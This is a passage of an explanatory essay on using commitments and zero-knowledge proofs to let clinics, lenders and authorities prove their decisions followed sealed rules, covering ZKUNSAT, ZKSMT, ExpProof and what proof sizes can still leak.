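The seal is called a commitment. To commit to its rules, the clinic could hash them together with a long random number, as it could for F1 in its log, and publish the hash. The commitment is *hiding*, because nobody can work out the rules from the hash, and *binding*, because the clinic can't later find different rules that produce the same hash. The clinic can open the commitment by revealing the rules and the random number, so that anyone can hash them again and compare the result with the published hash.

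A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Ann wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, differ in colour. The friend hides them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, and shows them again. Ann tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The friend never learns which ball is red. Each of Ann's answers contains only what he already knew, so he could have written down the whole conversation without her. Cryptographers similarly define zero knowledge by requiring that a program without the secret could produce the same exchange.

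A prover and a verifier both know a public statement x, and the prover also has a secret w. The prover shows that a checking program P accepts the pair, so that P(x, w) = 1. An honest prover always succeeds, and a dishonest one has a negligible chance of success.

### The clinic's refusal, step by step

1. **Sealing the rules.** The clinic commits to R1, R2, R3 and its list of immunosuppressant drugs, and publishes the commitment where every patient sees the same value.
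2. **Sealing the record.** The clinic commits to Ann's record. Her doctor gives her the record and its random number, so she can check that the sealed version is correct.
3. **Proving the refusal.** When the program refuses the vaccine, it proves this statement: "I know rules and a record that match these two commitments, and together they entail that Ann gets no live vaccine."
4. **Checking the proof.** Ann's phone checks the proof against the two commitments and the answer she received.

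Ann now knows that the clinic didn't make up a rule for her that morning. The receptionist could also check a proof, and would learn only the result, "refused". The clinic's fixed sentence about "a condition on file" protects Ann just as well, but the receptionist has to trust that it's true.

Ben's "allowed" needs a different proof, because the program allows whatever it can't derive a reason to refuse. The clinic has to show that some assignment of true and false makes all the sealed rules and facts true without Ben being refused. Cryptographers already had efficient methods for proving that such an assignment exists. Ann's refusal is harder to prove, because the clinic must show that no assignment makes the rules and facts true without Ann being refused.

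### Checking a refutation without seeing it

Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge*, developed a practical method for this harder case. It uses *clauses*, which are statements joined by "or". Suppose Mia, another patient, is pregnant. Let p mean "Mia is pregnant" and r mean "Mia gets no live vaccine". To prove r, the program assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction among three clauses:

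- p (Mia's record)
- ¬p ∨ r (rule R1)
- ¬r (the assumption)

Resolution combines two clauses when one contains a statement and the other contains its negation. It removes the statement and its negation and joins whatever is left. Resolving the first two clauses gives r, and resolving r with ¬r gives the empty clause, which nothing can make true. The three clauses therefore contradict each other, so r follows from the record and the rule. This two-step derivation, called a resolution refutation, is easy to check, but anyone who reads it learns that Mia is pregnant.

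ZKUNSAT, a program by Luo and colleagues, turns each clause into a polynomial so that it can check the steps while the clauses stay hidden. Each statement gets a number, and the numbers for a statement and its negation add up to 1. For example, let p be 3, ¬p be −2, r be 5 and ¬r be −4. Each clause becomes the polynomial that equals zero at the numbers of its statements.

| Clause | Polynomial |
|---|---|
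| p | X − 3 |
| ¬p ∨ r | (X + 2)(X − 5) |
| ¬r | X + 4 |
| r, from the first step | X − 5 |
| Empty clause, from the second step | 1 |

The first step is valid if the polynomial for p divides (X − 5)(X − 3) and the polynomial for ¬p ∨ r divides (X − 5)(X + 2). The prover commits to the missing factors, here X − 5 and 1, and the two sides use the sealed values to check the multiplications at a random point. Two different polynomials almost never agree at a random point, because the program uses a number system with 2¹²⁸ elements instead of ordinary integers. The verifier learns that each step uses earlier clauses, but not which ones. At the end, the two sides confirm that the last polynomial is 1.

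In the main version of the protocol, the starting clauses are public and only the refutation is secret. The clinic would have to hide the starting clauses too. Luo and colleagues write that the protocol also works on secret clauses that the prover has committed to. For secret software, however, someone still has to prove that the clauses describe the program correctly. This would be less of a problem for the clinic, because its rules are almost clauses already.

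They tested ZKUNSAT on proofs that software is free of certain errors. It checked proofs for four Linux and Windows device drivers in under five minutes each. Programs that calculate with decimal numbers produced much larger proofs, including these four:

| Program | Steps | Statements in largest clause | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| rlim-invariant | 481,000 | 198 | 32 minutes |
| interpolation | 135,000 | 790 | 63 minutes |
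| zonotope-tight | 64,000 | 2,887 | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| interpolation2 | 600,000 | 1,047 | ran out of memory |

### Larger proofs and richer rules

Memory remained the main obstacle. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which ZKUNSAT ran out of memory on 290 of 510 proofs. Modern solvers combine many resolution steps into one chain, but ZKUNSAT splits the chains up and has to store every intermediate clause. Karthikeyan and colleagues keep the chains and pad or cut them to the same length. With 16 steps per chain, their version checked 357 proofs, compared with 220 for ZKUNSAT.

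A lender's rules also need arithmetic. "Refuse anyone whose debt ratio exceeds 0.35" applies when 100 times the debt is greater than 35 times the income. *ZKSMT* (Luick, Kolesar and colleagues) describes a program that checks proofs containing this kind of comparison. The program took two seconds, mostly startup time, to check a six-step proof, while a general-purpose zero-knowledge system took almost two hours. The program took about three hours to check a proof with 200,000 steps.

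Other researchers have extended the method to more expressive logics. *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (Karthikeyan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) handles formulas with "for all" and "there exists", which can describe a plan that works whatever an opponent does. Of the test formulas for which the researchers could obtain a suitable proof, their program checked 72 percent within 100 seconds. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built zkPi for proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. According to *microlean macrolean*, a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, zkPi leaves out several important features of Lean.

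### Proving that an explanation is honest

A lender could also give customers an explanation and prove that it computed the explanation correctly. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does this for LIME, a common way to explain a complicated model. LIME creates random variations of an applicant's data, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted sum that imitates the model for similar applicants. The largest weights form the explanation.

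A dishonest lender could cheat by running LIME on a harmless substitute model, or by picking variations that make the decision look fair. In ExpProof, the lender commits to its real model beforehand. A random number from the lender and one from the customer together determine the variations, so neither side can choose them. The lender then proves that it ran the committed model on those variations and that its weighted sum is close to the best possible fit.

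For small neural networks, with two layers of 16 units, producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half. Checking one took about 0.12 seconds, and no proof was larger than about 13 kilobytes. A second version first looks for a similar case with a different decision, which can make the explanation more meaningful. It took nearly five minutes per proof and 0.3 seconds per check. Yadav and colleagues also tested random forests, but with only five or six trees. A lender with a larger model and thousands of applications a day would need much more computing power, but its customers would still need little.

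A lender can get around ExpProof by training a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations. The proof would still be valid because the lender did compute the explanation from the sealed model. Yadav and colleagues note that preventing this would require a proof of how the lender trained the model.

### What a valid proof can still reveal

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't hide the answer it proves, so anyone who sees "refused" can still infer that the patient is more likely to take methotrexate. ExpProof has a similar limit, since it guarantees only that the proof reveals nothing about the model beyond what the predictions and explanations already reveal.

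The size of a proof can reveal more than the answer does. ZKUNSAT discloses the number of steps and the size of the largest clause. Mia's refutation has two steps, and no clause contains more than two statements. The largest clause in Ann's refutation contains three statements, and there are four steps because the program must combine her prescription, the list of drugs, and rules R3 and R2. A receptionist who knows the rules could tell from the size alone that Mia is pregnant and Ann takes an immunosuppressant. To prevent this, the clinic would have to pad every proof to the same size.

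Faster methods often disclose more. ZKSMT reveals how many times the proof uses each type of logical step. Grouping clauses by size can make the method for formulas with "for all" and "there exists" about twice as fast, but it reveals roughly how many clauses of each size there are. *VerfGraph* (2026), which proves the answers to queries on a secret graph database, notes that the sizes of intermediate results depend on private data.

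Even padding can fail if the prover repeats a proof with different settings. Suppose a proof has six steps in two chains, and the verifier wants to know whether the chains have three steps each or one and five. If the prover cuts the proof into chains of three, the three-and-three proof needs two chains and the one-and-five proof needs three. The verifier can tell them apart because the number of chains is public. Karthikeyan and colleagues therefore warn users to choose the chain length without looking at the proof, and never to run the same proof with several lengths.

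Probing also still works. Proofs would even make a customer's search for a lender's limit more reliable, because each answer is certain to be correct and the commitment guarantees that the limit hasn't changed between queries.

### Verifying a decision and understanding it

The P2P Foundation's *Accountable Algorithms* quotes the computer scientist Ed Felten, a co-author of the paper of the same name, on two kinds of openness. The public can know what an algorithm is, or it can verify afterwards that a particular result was correct. A zero-knowledge proof can let the public verify the result without revealing the algorithm.

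For a lottery, verification may be all that people want. A traveller picked at random for an airport search doesn't expect a reason, only assurance that nobody rigged the draw. A refused borrower usually needs more. A lender could prove to Dana that its sealed rule turns her credit file into 650 points, and she still wouldn't know that the file contained errors or that they had led the lender to refuse her the loan.

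A valid proof also does not show that the rule is fair or lawful. If the clinic had sealed a rule that refuses everyone from a certain street, it could prove that it had followed that rule too. Proving properties of the rule itself could partly address this problem. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) shows how a company can prove that secret software meets a public specification. A lender might similarly prove that its score never uses an applicant's age. But someone must first state the requirement exactly, and a score that ignores age may still use something closely related to it, such as length of credit history.

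Proofs would be most useful to an auditor or regulator who has already read the rules. An authority could inspect a lender's rules in private, as the EU court's procedure allows, and record the commitment that matches them. Proofs would then show that the lender was still applying the approved version, and the authority wouldn't need to see any customer's data. *Show Me You Comply… Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) proposes a system for producing such compliance proofs for AI models.

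The lender would need proofs that it can store. ZKUNSAT requires the prover and verifier to exchange messages, so an auditor checking last year's refusals would have to repeat the exchange with the lender. A later alternative, ZK-ProVer, avoids this but needs up to ten times as much memory.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies the idea to court-approved surveillance, where the suspect must not find out but the public wants to know that officials obey the rules. Judges, police and companies publish commitments to their actions and prove that these are consistent. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes public audits in which the rules are secret as well as the records. The public could then confirm that officials had followed a rule, but could not debate whether it was a good one. Kroll's talk *Accountable Algorithms* presents such proofs as evidence for political,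 legal and social oversight, which they can't replace.

A proof alone would probably not satisfy the EU court's ruling on credit scores either, since a few kilobytes of cryptographic data are even harder to understand than a complex formula. Ann's doctor also needs the actual reason, because the right treatment depends on it.

### From proposals to use

No organisation seems to have used zero-knowledge proofs to justify its decisions to the people they affect. Google has used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common type of encryption, according to *microlean macrolean*, but that proof concerned a technical result.

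A proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain comes closer. It would let an operator prove that a sealed policy allowed an AI agent's transaction, without publishing fraud rules that criminals could learn to avoid. The forum thread about it, *[Draft/Idea] Confidential Agent Policy Verdicts*, describes a proof that the policy returned "allow". The proof would reassure the other party to the transaction, but it would not help someone whose transaction the policy blocked.

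Turnkey's *introducing verifiable policy decisions* describes a commercial product that lets developers check how the company's systems applied a policy. The product relies on secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that can provide evidence of which software they are running, so users have to trust the hardware.
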